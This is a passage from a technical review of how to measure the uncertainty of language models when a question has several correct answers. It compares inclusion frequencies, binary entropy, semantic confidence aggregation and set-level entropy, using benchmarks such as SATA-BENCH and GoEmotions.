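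Suppose, as in their illustration, that 30% of raters accept both "yes" and "no", 20% accept only "yes" and 50% accept only "no". If the raters who accept both pick at random when forced to choose, the result is 35% "yes" and 65% "no". A group in which 35% accept only "yes" and 65% accept only "no" would produce the same result. Response sets distinguish the two groups, since "yes" appears in 50% of the first group's sets and 35% of the second's.

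Guerdan and colleagues prove that no number of forced choices can recover the distribution of response sets unless the task has a separate option for every possible set. For a yes-or-no rating, adding a "maybe" option for raters who accept both answers is enough. A question about four drugs would need 15 options, one for each non-empty set, so it is simpler to ask for the set directly.

In their experiments on 11 rating tasks, this loss of information led to worse choices of judge. Judges that looked best under forced choice performed up to about 30% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The experiments tested how to select a judge, not how to measure uncertainty, but the same arithmetic applies to name-one questions. Suppose a model's single answer is a random pick from the list it would otherwise write. If it lists acetaminophen and aspirin half the time and ibuprofen and naproxen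 the other half, each drug makes up a quarter of its single answers. The same is true if every list contains all four drugs.

### How models write a list

A list-all question avoids this problem. One reply would be enough if the model's token probabilities at the start of the list already showed which labels would follow. Ma and colleagues tested whether they do.

The main experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in base, instruction-tuned and further fine-tuned versions. Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The datasets were SemEval (tweets labeled with up to 11 emotions), GoEmotions (comments labeled with emotions), MFRC (comments labeled with moral foundations such as care and loyalty) and Boxes (puzzles about which objects are in which box). Each time a model began to write a label, the team recorded the probability of every label's first token and rescaled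 these probabilities to add up to one.

At each step, the models, especially larger and fine-tuned ones, tended to put most of their probability on one label. After writing the first label, a model would put most of its probability on another, even if that label's probability had been close to zero one step earlier.

The second-ranked label at the first step was a poor guide to which label the model wrote next. On SemEval, it failed to come next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases, depending on the model. In 78.4% to 90.4% of those cases, it never appeared at all, even though the model went on to write at least one more label. The probabilities also gave little indication of when a list would end, because they were mostly the same at the last label as at earlier ones. Qwen 2.5 models behaved the same way.

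The inclusion frequency q_k estimates the probability that label k appears anywhere in the list:

π_k = Σ P(list), summed over all lists that contain k

The probabilities at the first step describe only which label comes first. Suppose a model always writes "acetaminophen, aspirin, ibuprofen, naproxen" in that order. Its first-step probabilities for these labels are 1, 0, 0 and 0, but their inclusion frequencies are all 1 because every answer contains all four. Probabilities at later steps depend on the labels already written, so they aren't inclusion frequencies either. A better model would not remove this difference, because the probabilities at any one step must add up to 1, while inclusion frequencies can add up to the number of labels.

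As a remedy, Ma and colleagues propose recording the probabilities at every step of a reply and giving each label the highest value it reaches. This method, called max-over-generations, needs no extra model calls. To test it, they compared each label's probability with the share of human annotators who chose that label. The table shows results for the 70B instruction-tuned model on 200 texts from each dataset. Distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all labels, so lower is better. F1 combines precision (the share of chosen labels that are right) with recall (the share of right labels that the model chose), and higher is better.

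| Method | Distance, GoEmotions | F1, GoEmotions | Distance, MFRC | F1, MFRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, each label compared with "none" | 4.71 | 0.27 | 1.85 | 0.51 |
| Labels the model actually wrote | 1.31 | 0.39 | 1.07 | 0.59 |
| Highest probability over all steps | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| One question per label | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.27 | 0.51 |
| Comparisons in pairs | 2.64 | 0.41 | 2.11 | 0.41 |

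Max-over-generations is much better than using the first step alone, but only slightly better than taking the labels the model wrote. On GoEmotions, it doesn't improve F1 over those labels, but it reduces negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident errors, from 24.11 to 4.04. Ma and colleagues warn, though, that when most labels don't apply, giving every label the same low probability, such as 0.1, often does very well on both distance and likelihood.

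Max-over-generations also doesn't produce inclusion frequencies. If a model writes "acetaminophen, aspirin" half the time and "ibuprofen, naproxen" the other half, all four drugs have an inclusion frequency of 0.5. But if the one recorded reply is "acetaminophen, aspirin", the highest probabilities are 0.5 for acetaminophen, 1 for aspirin, 0.5 for ibuprofen and 0 for naproxen.

Sampling whole lists directly estimates how often the model includes each label, but a small sample gives only rough estimates. With 12 samples and a true inclusion probability of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.14. A label that belongs to 10% of the model's lists has a 28% chance of appearing in none of the 12.

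### Lists that are too short or too long

A label may also be missing because the model stopped too early. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025) measured this in *SATA-BENCH* with 1,604 "select all that apply" questions on subjects such as news, law and biomedicine. Every question had at least two right options, and the researchers told the models this in the prompt. They tested 27 models, all from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

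OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match rate, choosing all the right options and no wrong ones on 41.8% of questions. Its precision was 87.5% and its recall 81.2%, so it usually found most of the right options but not all of them. Of the 27 models, 25 chose too few options on average. Llama 3.1 70B chose 1.12 too few per question and had an exact-match rate of only 17.9%, despite a precision of 89.6%. Precision may be high partly because the wrong options were easy to rule out, since the team drew many of them at random from a larger pool of labels.

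The average error can be close to zero when errors in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4.1 chose 0.04 options too few on average, but it chose the right number on only 45.5% of questions.

Telling three models how many options were right for each question raised their average exact-match rate from 33.0% to 53.95%. Xu and colleagues conclude that models can often identify individual right answers but fail to determine how many there are. This is plausible, but the gain overstates the problem because the number also rules out many wrong sets. For example, nine options can form 502 sets of two or more labels but only 84 sets of exactly three. In practice, the number of right labels is usually unknown, and giving the models the benchmark's average number instead lowered the rate to 27.3%.

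Asking models to examine each option individually within a single prompt didn't help either. The exact-match rate fell to 30.5%, and the average shortfall grew from 0.25 to 0.64 options. Seven smaller models also answered a separate yes-or-no question about every option. This took 15,517 forward passes (runs of the model) over the whole benchmark, compared with 1,650 for choosing options from the first token's probabilities. The exact-match rate rose from 3.0% to 25.5% for Phi3-7B and from 6.3% to 25.6% for Qwen2.5-14B.

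Asking about each option separately can also lead a model to say yes too often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B found 89.5% of the right options this way, but its precision was 40.3% and it almost never got a whole set right. This model normally reasons before it answers, and reading only its first token prevents that, which may explain part of the failure.

Xu and colleagues propose a method called Choice Funnel, which needs less computation. It picks the most probable option, removes it from the list and prompts the model again, correcting at each step for the model's bias toward certain option letters. After the first pick, it adds "None of the above" and stops if the model chooses that. It can also stop at a probability threshold. In the paper's text, it stops when the probability falls below the threshold, but in the printed algorithm it stops when the probability rises above it. The printed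 version fits the team's observation that probability is divided among several correct options at first and concentrates on the last one remaining. For Phi3-7B, Choice Funnel reached an exact-match rate of 29.3% with 6,339 passes. It returns a single set, so it can improve an answer but doesn't measure the answer's uncertainty.

The prompt also influences how many labels a model gives. Ma and colleagues found that the share of replies with several labels roughly followed the share of worked examples with several labels. The order of labels in the instructions also had strong effects, and Xu and colleagues found that some models avoided certain option letters even when those options were right. The worked examples should therefore stay fixed across samples and contain sets of realistic sizes. Shuffling the options between samples prevents the same label from always being in a disadvantaged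 position, but it will also cause some of the disagreement between samples.

### From text to labels

When the labels come from a fixed list, turning a reply into a set depends mostly on the reply's format. Xu and colleagues asked for answers in a structured format and extracted the options with exact and approximate matching. Extraction failed in fewer than 3% of cases for the larger models, and another language model and human labellers handled those cases. It failed in more than 5% of cases for smaller models, so the team used token probabilities to determine those models' answers instead.

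A fixed list of labels makes matching easier but changes the task. A model may select naproxen from the list without being able to produce it unprompted, and it cannot give a right answer that isn't on the list. Open answers allow any label, so the software has to decide which expressions refer to the same label. It also has to interpret the surrounding text, because "Avoid aspirin" mentions aspirin without including it in the answer.

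Unmerged synonyms distort inclusion frequencies as well as entropy. If seven of 12 lists contain "acetaminophen" and the other five contain "paracetamol", the frequencies are 0.58 and 0.42 instead of a single frequency of 1. If one list contains both names, the drug should count only once. Ma and colleagues had a smaller version of this problem even with fixed labels, because "happy" and "Happy" are different tokens. They used the higher of the two scores.

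A dictionary of drug names can handle most synonyms for drugs. For other subjects, one could apply the entailment test from semantic entropy to single items instead of whole replies. But small error rates add up over a list. If the software maps each label correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it gets every label right in only 81% of four-label lists.

Merging too many labels can hide disagreement between sampled lists. If half the lists contain ibuprofen and the other half naproxen, each has an inclusion frequency of 0.5. Both are non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), and a mapping that replaces them with "NSAID" gives that label a frequency of 1, even though the difference may matter to someone who can take only one of them.

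Labels at different levels of detail need to be converted to a common level. Software can replace "ibuprofen" with "NSAID", but if a reply says only "an NSAID", software cannot tell which drug it refers to. Researchers often choose a coarse level for convenience. Ma and colleagues grouped the 27 emotions in GoEmotions into seven, with amusement, excitement and love all counting as joy. The biomedical questions in *SATA-BENCH* use 15 broad subject headings, although experts had given each article 10 to 15 more specific ones. Uncertainty scores calculated at these coarse levels do not measure disagreement among the more specific labels within a category. The best level is usually the one at which a mistake would change what the user does. The reference answers must use the same level as the samples.

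One expression can also stand for several labels. Excedrin, a brand-name painkiller, contains acetaminophen, aspirin and caffeine, so a mapping to active ingredients would turn it into three labels. A mapping to products would keep it as one label.

Empty replies need separate treatment because an empty label set can be a valid answer, meaning that none of the labels apply. This answer is common in some tasks, with no label on 78% of the examples in MFRC and 29% of those in GoEmotions. If eight of 12 replies are empty and the other four contain only "care", the inclusion frequency of "care" is 0.33, but discarding the empty replies would raise it to 1.

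A refusal, an "I don't know" or a reply that the software cannot read is not an empty set. If nine of 12 replies contain aspirin and the software cannot read the other three, counting those three as empty sets lowers aspirin's inclusion frequency from 1 to 0.75. It is safer to repeat unreadable samples and report how many there were. Dropping them can bias the result if long lists fail more often, for example because they reach the length limit. Refusals and "I don't know" replies are worth counting separately because they may themselves be a sign of uncertainty.

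### Four patterns of samples

Once every reply is a set, the samples can agree or disagree in different ways. The four patterns below each have 12 samples and are test cases for the scores. The letters stand for labels, and the last four columns show their inclusion frequencies.

| Pattern | Samples | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six {A, B, C} and six {A, B} | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
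| 2 | Six {A, B} and six {C, D} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, D}, {B, C}, {B, D} and {C, D}, twice each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Twelve {A, B}, when the right answer is {A, B, C} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In pattern 1, the samples differ only in whether they include one particular label. Patterns 2 and 3 have identical inclusion frequencies, but the samples in pattern 2 alternate between two fixed pairs, while every possible pair appears equally often in pattern 3.

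In pattern 4, the model leaves out the same correct label every time. The short answers in *SATA-BENCH* make this error plausible, but they don't show how common it is. Xu and colleagues ran most models at temperature 0 to make the output as deterministic as possible, so their results cannot show whether a model would keep leaving out the same label when sampled repeatedly at a higher temperature.

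## Scoring each label separately

The simplest score for sampled sets pools every mention of every label and takes the entropy of the pool, as if each mention were a separate answer. In pattern 1, where six samples are {A, B, C} and six are {A, B}, the pool holds 12 mentions of A, 12 of B and six of C. Their shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so

H = 0.4 × 1.322 + 0.4 × 1.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 ≈ 1.52 bits

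In patterns 2 and 3, four labels have equal shares, which gives 2 bits. Pattern 4 has twelve identical answers, {A, B}, but still gets 1 bit because each answer contains two labels. A model that answered {A} six times and {B} six times would also get 1 bit, and one that repeated the same six labels every time would get 2.58 bits.

The effect of set size can be separated out exactly. If m is the average number of labels per sample and q_k is the inclusion frequency of label k, then

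H = log₂ m + (1/m) Σ q_k log₂(1/q_k)

The first term depends only on the size of the sets. The second is zero when every sample contains the same labels. For pattern 1 the terms are 1.32 and 0.20 bits, and for pattern 4 they are 1 and 0 bits.

Pooling also ignores empty answers. If six samples are empty and six are {A}, every label mentioned is A, so the entropy is 0 bits even though the model is evenly split on whether A applies. Subtracting log₂ m fixes both this case and pattern 4. But the remaining term measures only how surprising a label's appearance is, and a label's absence from one list in 12 is also a sign of doubt.

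### Adding up the doubt about each label

Binary entropy covers both presence and absence. It treats each label as a yes-or-no question:

h(q_k) = − q_k log₂ q_k − (1 − q_k) log₂(1 − q_k)

The entropy h(q_k) is 0 if a label is in every sample or in none, and peaks at 1 bit when the inclusion frequency q_k is 0.5. Summing it over all labels gives a score for the whole question. The formula comes from work on classifiers. *VI-PANN* (2024), for example, uses it for sound recordings that can belong to several classes at once.

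| Pattern | Samples | Entropy of pooled mentions | Summed binary entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Six {A, B, C} and six {A, B} | 1.52 bits | 1 bit |
| 2 | Six {A, B} and six {C, D} | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| 3 | Each of the six possible pairs, twice | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| 4 | Twelve {A, B} | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Pattern 4 now scores 0 bits, as it should on a measure of disagreement. In pattern 1, the entire 1 bit comes from label C, so the score also shows which label is uncertain.

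Inclusion frequencies ignore the order of a list, which is useful because order is unstable. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times each for two countries. Two answers from the same engine to the same prompt had different first items 32% of the time. In about four in ten of those cases, both lists contained both of those first items. On average, two lists shared 60% of the items that appeared in either. The team recommends reporting how often each item appears, with a margin of error for each.

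### Adding up the probabilities of plausible answers

For name-one questions, Wang and colleagues propose Semantic Confidence Aggregation (SCA). If a model divides its answers between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, neither has a high share, so SCA adds their probabilities together. It starts like semantic entropy, by sampling answers and grouping them by meaning. Each group C gets the total

P(C) = Σ p(s), summed over the sampled answers s in C

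where p(s) is the probability of generating the whole answer, the product of its token probabilities. The score is then

SCA = Σ P(C), summed over all groups with P(C) > τ

The threshold τ excludes groups that may have come up by chance. The team tuned it on 20% of MACE, their benchmark of name-one questions, and tested on the rest. For Llama-3.1-70B the best value was 0.05, but setting τ to 0 worked equally well because improbable groups add little to the total. With τ at 0, grouping doesn't change the total, so SCA doesn't need a second model to compare meanings.

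The paper tests two variants. SNCA divides each group's total by the total of all groups, while SFCA replaces each group's total with the group's share of the samples. When τ is 0, both variants add up shares that sum to 1, so every question gets the same score. Each pair of a right and a wrong answer is then a tie, which counts as half, so AUROC is exactly 50 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

A higher threshold prevents these ties, but it also removes much of the aggregation. The best threshold for SNCA on Llama-3.1-70B was 0.5, and at most one group can hold more than half of the total, so the score is either that group's share or zero. On the full mixture of questions with one, two, four and six right answers, SNCA reached 70.5 and SFCA 73.0, both below plain consistency at 75.3.

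SCA avoids the ties because raw probabilities have no fixed total. A model that is guessing may scatter its samples over many answers with tiny probabilities, and their sum stays small. Normalizing would hide this, because the normalized probabilities would add up to 1 even if every answer were very improbable.

### How repeated samples change the score

According to the paper's appendix, the sums cover all 20 samples, including repeats, so a group's total can exceed 1. About 10% of Llama-3.1-70B's groups totaled 1 or more, while over 70% totaled less than 0.1. SCA can therefore rank questions, but it doesn't estimate the probability that an answer is right.

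Counting repeats also changes what the score measures. An answer with probability p appears in about 20p of the 20 samples and adds p each time, so it contributes about 20p². With τ at 0, the expected score is

20 × Σ p(s)², summed over all possible answers s

This is 20 times the probability that two samples match word for word. It measures agreement, and it falls when several correct answers share the probability.

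The table compares four invented models. Each answer has only one wording, and the remaining probability is scattered over answers too rare to matter.

| Answers with substantial probability | Share of the most common answer | Expected SCA, repeats counted | Expected sum, each answer counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer, 0.9 | 0.9 | 16.2 | 0.90 |
| Two right answers, 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 0.90 |
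| Six right answers, 0.15 each | 0.15 | 2.7 | 0.87 |
| One wrong answer, 0.4 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.40 |

The model with six right answers is right 90% of the time, but it scores lower than the model that favours a wrong answer when repeats are counted. Consistency confidence also ranks the two models in the wrong order. Counting each distinct answer once would rank them correctly.

But counting each distinct answer once can make a model that is guessing look confident. If a model guesses evenly among ten options, the distinct answers in 20 samples would make up about 88% of its probability on average, so it would look as confident as the model with six right answers. With repeats counted, its expected score is only 2. Wang and colleagues did not test counting each distinct answer once, so their results don't show which method would do better in practice.

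Different wordings of the same answer cause a similar problem. If a model gives the one right answer with probability 0.9 but splits that probability evenly among three wordings, the expected score with repeats falls from 16.2 to 5.4. Grouping samples by meaning doesn't prevent this, because each sample still adds only the probability of its own wording.

### How large the gain is

On single-answer questions, SCA with no threshold has an AUROC of 80.5 for Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 80.2 for consistency, but the difference is not statistically significant. On the full mixture, SCA's AUROC is 1.4 points higher, a significant difference. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a right and a wrong answer, SCA would put about 14 more in the correct order than consistency would.

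SCA was meant to stop AUROC from falling when questions have different numbers of right answers. AUROC still falls by 3.8 points with SCA from single-answer questions to the full mixture, compared with 4.9 points with consistency, so SCA removes less than a quarter of the loss. This is probably because counting repeats still penalizes models that alternate between right answers, as the arithmetic above shows.

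The other open models show small gains too. The table gives AUROC on the full mixture.

| Model | Consistency | Perplexity | SCA, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.0 | 75.4 | 77.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.3 | 73.8 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.3 | 75.4 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.2 | 76.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.3 | 73.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.8 | 77.4 | 78.4 |

SCA beats both methods on all six models, so the improvement is probably real. But for the three largest Qwen models it is only about one point better than perplexity, which needs one answer instead of 20. On Qwen2.5-32B, asking the model whether its own answer was true worked better than SCA, scoring 77.0. Consistency also beat SCA, 78.0 to 75.6, on 500 questions from Natural Questions, a single-answer dataset, though with a sample of that size the difference could be due to chance.

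SCA also requires token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Wang and colleagues report no SCA results for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek-V3, which they used through an API. SCA therefore remains untested on GPT-4o, the model whose consistency confidence fell most as the number of right answers grew.

SCA does not suit list-all questions because it assumes that different answers can be right at the same time. In pattern 2, at most one of {A, B} and {C, D} can be the full set of right labels, but SCA would add their probabilities and count both as support for the answer.

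### Longer names and longer lists

Because p(s) is a product, it tends to shrink as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token name has a probability of 0.81 and a six-token name 0.53. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) identifies this bias in scores based on sequence probability and finds that several other uncertainty scores also correlate with length. SCA could therefore rank a question about people with long names below an equally easy one about short numbers. The MACE results largely hide this problem because the team calculated AUROC within each subject area, comparing people with people and numbers with numbers, and then averaged the values.

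Summed binary entropy depends on length in a different way, since every doubtful label adds to the total. A list of ten labels that each have an inclusion frequency of 0.9 scores 4.69 bits, while a list with one label at 0.5 and nine at 1 scores only 1 bit. Whether this is a fault depends on the use. If the ten doubts are independent and the frequencies match the true probabilities, all ten labels are right only 35% of the time, so the high score is appropriate for a user who needs the whole list to be right. But nine of the labels are right on average, so the score is too pessimistic for a user who can work with a mostly right list.

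Dividing by the number of labels creates the opposite problem, because one doubtful label among many certain ones barely raises the average. It also requires deciding which labels to count. If there are thousands of possible labels and most never appear, averaging over all of them would give a value close to zero for almost any answer.

*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) corrects uncertainty scores for text length by estimating how uncertainty changes with length and removing that trend. If quality also depends on length, the method uses examples with known quality to estimate how much of the trend reflects real differences in quality. One could correct for the number of labels in the same way, but this would require examples with known right answers, because longer lists are usually less likely to be entirely right.

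### Labels that never appear

A label that appears in none of the sampled lists has an inclusion frequency of 0 and a binary entropy of 0 bits, so the score counts it as certainly wrong. But the label may be missing only by chance. At 95% confidence, a label absent from 12 lists could still have a true inclusion probability of up to 22%, which would add 0.76 bits.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, studied the same problem with single answers. They found that count-based semantic entropy is too low at the usual sample sizes because it leaves out meanings the model could have produced but didn't. Their correction starts from an estimate that ecologists use for species they have not yet seen:

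coverage = 1 − f₁ / n

Here n is the number of samples and f₁ is the number of groups that appear only once. If ten samples form groups of 5, 3, 1 and 1, the coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. Dividing the four observed groups by 0.8 gives an estimate of five possible meanings. McCabe and colleagues treat coverage as the share of possible meanings that have appeared, but the formula estimates the total probability of those meanings, which equals that share only if all meanings are equally likely.

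The team's best version combines this estimate with a measure of how strongly the answers entail one another. They tested it with ten samples on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with 1 to 15 reference answers. They took the entropy computed from 100 samples and token probabilities as the true value. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error was 1.68 without the correction and 0.80 with it.

A similar estimate works for sets. The number of new labels the next list would add is roughly the number of labels that appear in exactly one list, divided by the number of lists. If three labels appear in only one of 12 lists, the next list should contain about 0.25 new labels, so it may be worth drawing more samples.

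This doesn't help with pattern 4, where C is right but the model never includes it. No label there appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. Drawing more samples would not help either, because a label with an inclusion probability of zero never appears in the lists.

Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a real case of lists that agree perfectly but leave out a plausible label. They asked chatbots for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka. ChatGPT and Gemini named Kambala first every time, while Perplexity gave the same three sports every time, without Kambala. Summed binary entropy would be 0 bits for Perplexity's lists. All the lists may be right, since the prompt asked for only three sports, but a user couldn't tell from Perplexity's answers that Kambala was a candidate.

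### Errors the model is sure of

A wrong label that appears in every list also has a binary entropy of 0 bits. SCA has the same problem, because a wrong answer with a high probability adds as much to the total as a right one.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested how well agreement between samples separates right answers from wrong ones when a model is very confident (a probability of at least 0.95). AUROC was 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B, close to chance. The entropy of the token probabilities in the model's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732, but computing it requires access to the model's internals. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that all four main types of error detector, including those that don't compare samples, perform much worse on repeated errors. Both papers study single answers, but scoring each label separately adds no information that could expose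 a label the model always gets wrong.

### Earlier work on classifiers with very large label spaces

Researchers had studied per-label uncertainty before sampled lists made it relevant to language models. In *Uncertainty in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (2022), Jiang, Chang and colleagues worked with classifiers that pick a few labels, such as product categories, from as many as 2.8 million. They trained ten versions of each classifier and measured a label's uncertainty as the entropy or variance of the probabilities that the ten versions gave it. To measure uncertainty for a whole input, they added up the uncertainties of its labels, assuming the labels are independent.

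The scores for single labels were good at picking out labels that the classifier had wrongly ranked near the top. On Eurlex-4K, which has about 4,000 labels, scores from ten versions of the classifier had an AUROC of about 94, compared with 83.5 for one version. On a dataset with 670,000 labels, using ten versions raised AUROC from 80.7 to almost 96. With 2.8 million labels, however, ten versions did no better than one.

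The team tested whether the summed score could detect inputs from a dataset other than the one used for training. Results ranged from near perfect to chance, depending on how similar the datasets were, and using ten versions improved AUROC by less than three points. The sum can therefore detect some unfamiliar inputs, but the test didn't measure whether it can detect a wrong set of labels, which is what a user of list-all answers needs.

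To save time, Jiang and colleagues calculated uncertainty only for the 100 highest-ranked labels and gave all others a probability near zero. This shortcut is similar to treating labels that never appear in sampled lists as certainly absent. On two datasets, it made the calculation 30 and 110 times faster and lowered AUROC for single labels by 1.6 to 3.9 points. The loss could be larger with sampled lists, because they can include far fewer doubtful labels. Inputs in Eurlex-4K have about five labels on average, so even a dozen sampled lists would be short compared with a shortlist of 100.

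A high AUROC also doesn't mean that a label with a probability of 0.6 is right 60% of the time. Ullah and Zhang (2024), in *Labels in Extremes*, note that research on these classifiers had focused on ranking and not examined whether the probabilities were accurate. The same caution applies to inclusion frequencies, especially if a system uses a threshold for each label.

### Labels that depend on one another

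Adding up the labels' uncertainties ignores connections between them, which is why patterns 2 and 3 both get 4 bits. In pattern 2, a list that contains A also contains B and neither C nor D, so knowing whether A is present determines the whole list. The list therefore has only 1 bit of uncertainty, which the sum counts four times. In pattern 3, a list that contains A can also contain any one of the other three labels. The sum equals the entropy of the whole list only if the labels are independent, and otherwise it is too high.

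Inclusion frequencies can also suggest combinations that the model never gives. If A and B form one treatment and C and D another, all four drugs have a frequency of 0.5 in pattern 2, so the frequencies alone don't rule out combining A with C.

*Batch Selection for Multi-Label Classification Guided by Uncertainty and Dynamic Label Correlations* (2024) makes the same objection to adding up uncertainties when choosing training examples for classifiers. Its method also uses the mutual information between pairs of labels, which measures how much knowing one label reveals about another. For A and B, this is 1 bit in pattern 2 and 0.08 bits in pattern 3, so it distinguishes the patterns. But 15 labels form 105 pairs, and 12 samples are too few to estimate the mutual information well for that many pairs.

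These connections don't always matter. *From Multi-label Learning to Cross-Domain Transfer* (2022) describes an earlier proof that a classifier can minimize Hamming loss, which counts mistakes label by label, without modelling dependence between labels. In patterns 2 and 3, any two-label answer differs from the sampled lists by two labels on average, so a user who counts mistakes this way can treat the patterns as equal. A user who needs the whole list to be right can't, because the best list matches half of the samples in pattern 2 and only a sixth in pattern 3.

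## Scoring the set as one answer

A user who needs the whole list to be right can treat each sampled set as a single answer. Two samples then agree only if they contain exactly the same labels, in any order. If p(S) is the share of samples that consist of the set S, the entropy over distinct sets is

H = − Σ p(S) log₂ p(S)

Pattern 1 has two distinct sets with equal shares, so its entropy is 1 bit. Pattern 2 also has 1 bit, pattern 3 has log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits and pattern 4 has 0 bits. Unlike summed binary entropy, this score distinguishes pattern 2 from pattern 3, which matters to someone who needs the exact list.

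However, the most common set has a consistency confidence of 0.5 in both patterns 1 and 2. In pattern 1, every sample contains A and B, and only C is in doubt. In pattern 2, the model alternates between two lists with no labels in common. Giving both patterns the same score is reasonable if only a perfect list is useful, but not if a partly right list has some value, because {A, B} is at most one label away from any sample in pattern 1 but shares no label with half of the samples in pattern 2.

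Exact matching also becomes harsher as lists get longer, because every extra label is another chance for two sets to differ.

### Too many sets for a few samples

With K candidate labels there are 2^K possible sets, so four labels give 16 sets and 15 labels give 32,768. Park and Read (2022), in *Estimating Multi-label Accuracy using Labelset Distributions*, calculate that with 50 labels, a classifier that took one millisecond per set would need 35,702 years to compute the probability of every set. Sampling avoids this calculation, but they note that even a million samples would miss many rare sets, which makes the estimated entropy too low.

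Uncertainty estimates for language models usually use 10 or 20 samples. N samples can contain at most N distinct sets, so the estimated entropy cannot exceed log₂ N, which is 3.58 bits for 12 samples and 4.32 bits for 20. Suppose one question has five labels, another has ten, and the model includes each label independently with probability 1/2. The true entropies are 5 and 10 bits. With 12 samples, the estimates average about 3.26 and 3.57 bits, so the second is only about 10% higher than the first, although the true entropy is twice as high.

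The coverage correction that McCabe and colleagues use for single answers cannot fix this. It divides by the estimated coverage, which is 1 − 12/12 = 0 when all 12 sampled sets are different, so it gives no estimate.

Grouping the replies by entailment, without converting them to sets, is no more lenient than exact matching when replies partly overlap. "Acetaminophen and aspirin" entails "acetaminophen" but not the reverse, so the two replies go into separate groups and the drug they share does not count as agreement.

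*Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) addresses both unseen answers and one-way entailment, though for single answers. The example question is whose coronation William Walton wrote the march "Crown Imperial" for. The sampled answers are George VI (in two spellings), Queen Elizabeth II, "queen elizabeth" and Edward VIII. In one scenario, these answers have a total probability of 0.8. In the other, each answer is half as probable, so the total is 0.4. Semantic entropy rescales the probabilities to add up to one, so it is 1.55 bits in both scenarios, even though the total probability of unseen answers is 0.2 in the first and 0.6 in the second.

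Evidential semantic entropy keeps the missing probability and divides it equally among all the candidate meanings, including an extra one for "any other answer". It also treats "queen elizabeth" as a vague answer and splits that answer's probability between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. The entropy of the resulting distribution is 1.83 bits in the first scenario and 2.20 bits in the second.

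The team tested this score on four datasets and ten models, with five samples per question. It beat each of seven other scores in significantly more than half of the 40 comparisons, but often by a small margin. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.832, compared with 0.817 for semantic entropy. For this model, the unseen probability alone did slightly better than the full method on two datasets.

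The method would need changes before it could score lists. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues warn that long answers have low probabilities, which makes the unseen share look too large. In lists, the order of the labels can also do this, because it splits the probability of one set across many answers. Suppose a model always names the same four drugs but is equally likely to use any of the 24 possible orders. Five samples can cover at most 21% of the probability, so the method would treat at least 79% as unseen, even though every answer is the same set.

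The treatment of vague answers doesn't carry over either. "Queen elizabeth" leaves open which queen it means, but {A} as the answer to a list-all question excludes B.

### Estimating accuracy from the shares of the sets

Entropy is only one way to summarize how the probability is spread over sets. Park and Read compared seven such measures, using trained classifiers that assign a probability to every possible set of labels. They scaled each measure to be 0 if all sets are equally likely and 1 if one set has all the probability.

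| Measure | Calculated from |
|---|---|
| High probability | The largest share |
| Top gap | The largest share minus the second largest |
| Shannon entropy | − Σ p log p |
| Collision entropy | − log Σ p² |
| Min entropy | − log of the largest share |
| Gini impurity | Σ p(1 − p) |
| Chi-squared statistic | Squared differences between the shares and equal shares |

Several of these measures rank questions in the same order. Min entropy always agrees with the probability of the most likely set, and collision entropy, Gini impurity and the chi-squared statistic all depend on Σ p². For sampled lists, Gini impurity is the probability that two randomly drawn samples are different sets.

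All seven measures depend only on the shares, not on which labels the sets contain, so none can distinguish pattern 1 from pattern 2. Top gap doesn't distinguish pattern 3 from the other two either, because the two largest shares are equal in all three patterns.

The scaling can also make confidence too high when the probabilities come from a few samples. Scaled Shannon entropy is 1 − H/K, where K is the number of candidate labels. Pattern 2 gets a confidence of 0.75 with four candidates and 0.93 with 15, although the samples are identical. With 15 candidates, even 12 completely different sets would get 0.76, because H cannot exceed 3.58 bits for 12 samples.

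Park and Read wanted to know which measure best predicts a classifier's accuracy, which they defined in three ways. Exact match requires the whole set to be right. Hamming similarity is the fraction of candidate labels that the classifier gets right, including those it correctly leaves out. Jaccard similarity is the number of labels in both the predicted and true sets, divided by the number in either.

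One of their examples shows why the definition matters. A classifier assigns a probability of 33.3% to the set {C}, 25% each to {A} and {B}, and 16.7% to {A, B}. The table lists the expected accuracy of three possible answers.

| Answer | Exact match | Hamming similarity | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| {C} | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Empty set | 0 | 0.611 | 0 |
| {A, B} | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.417 |

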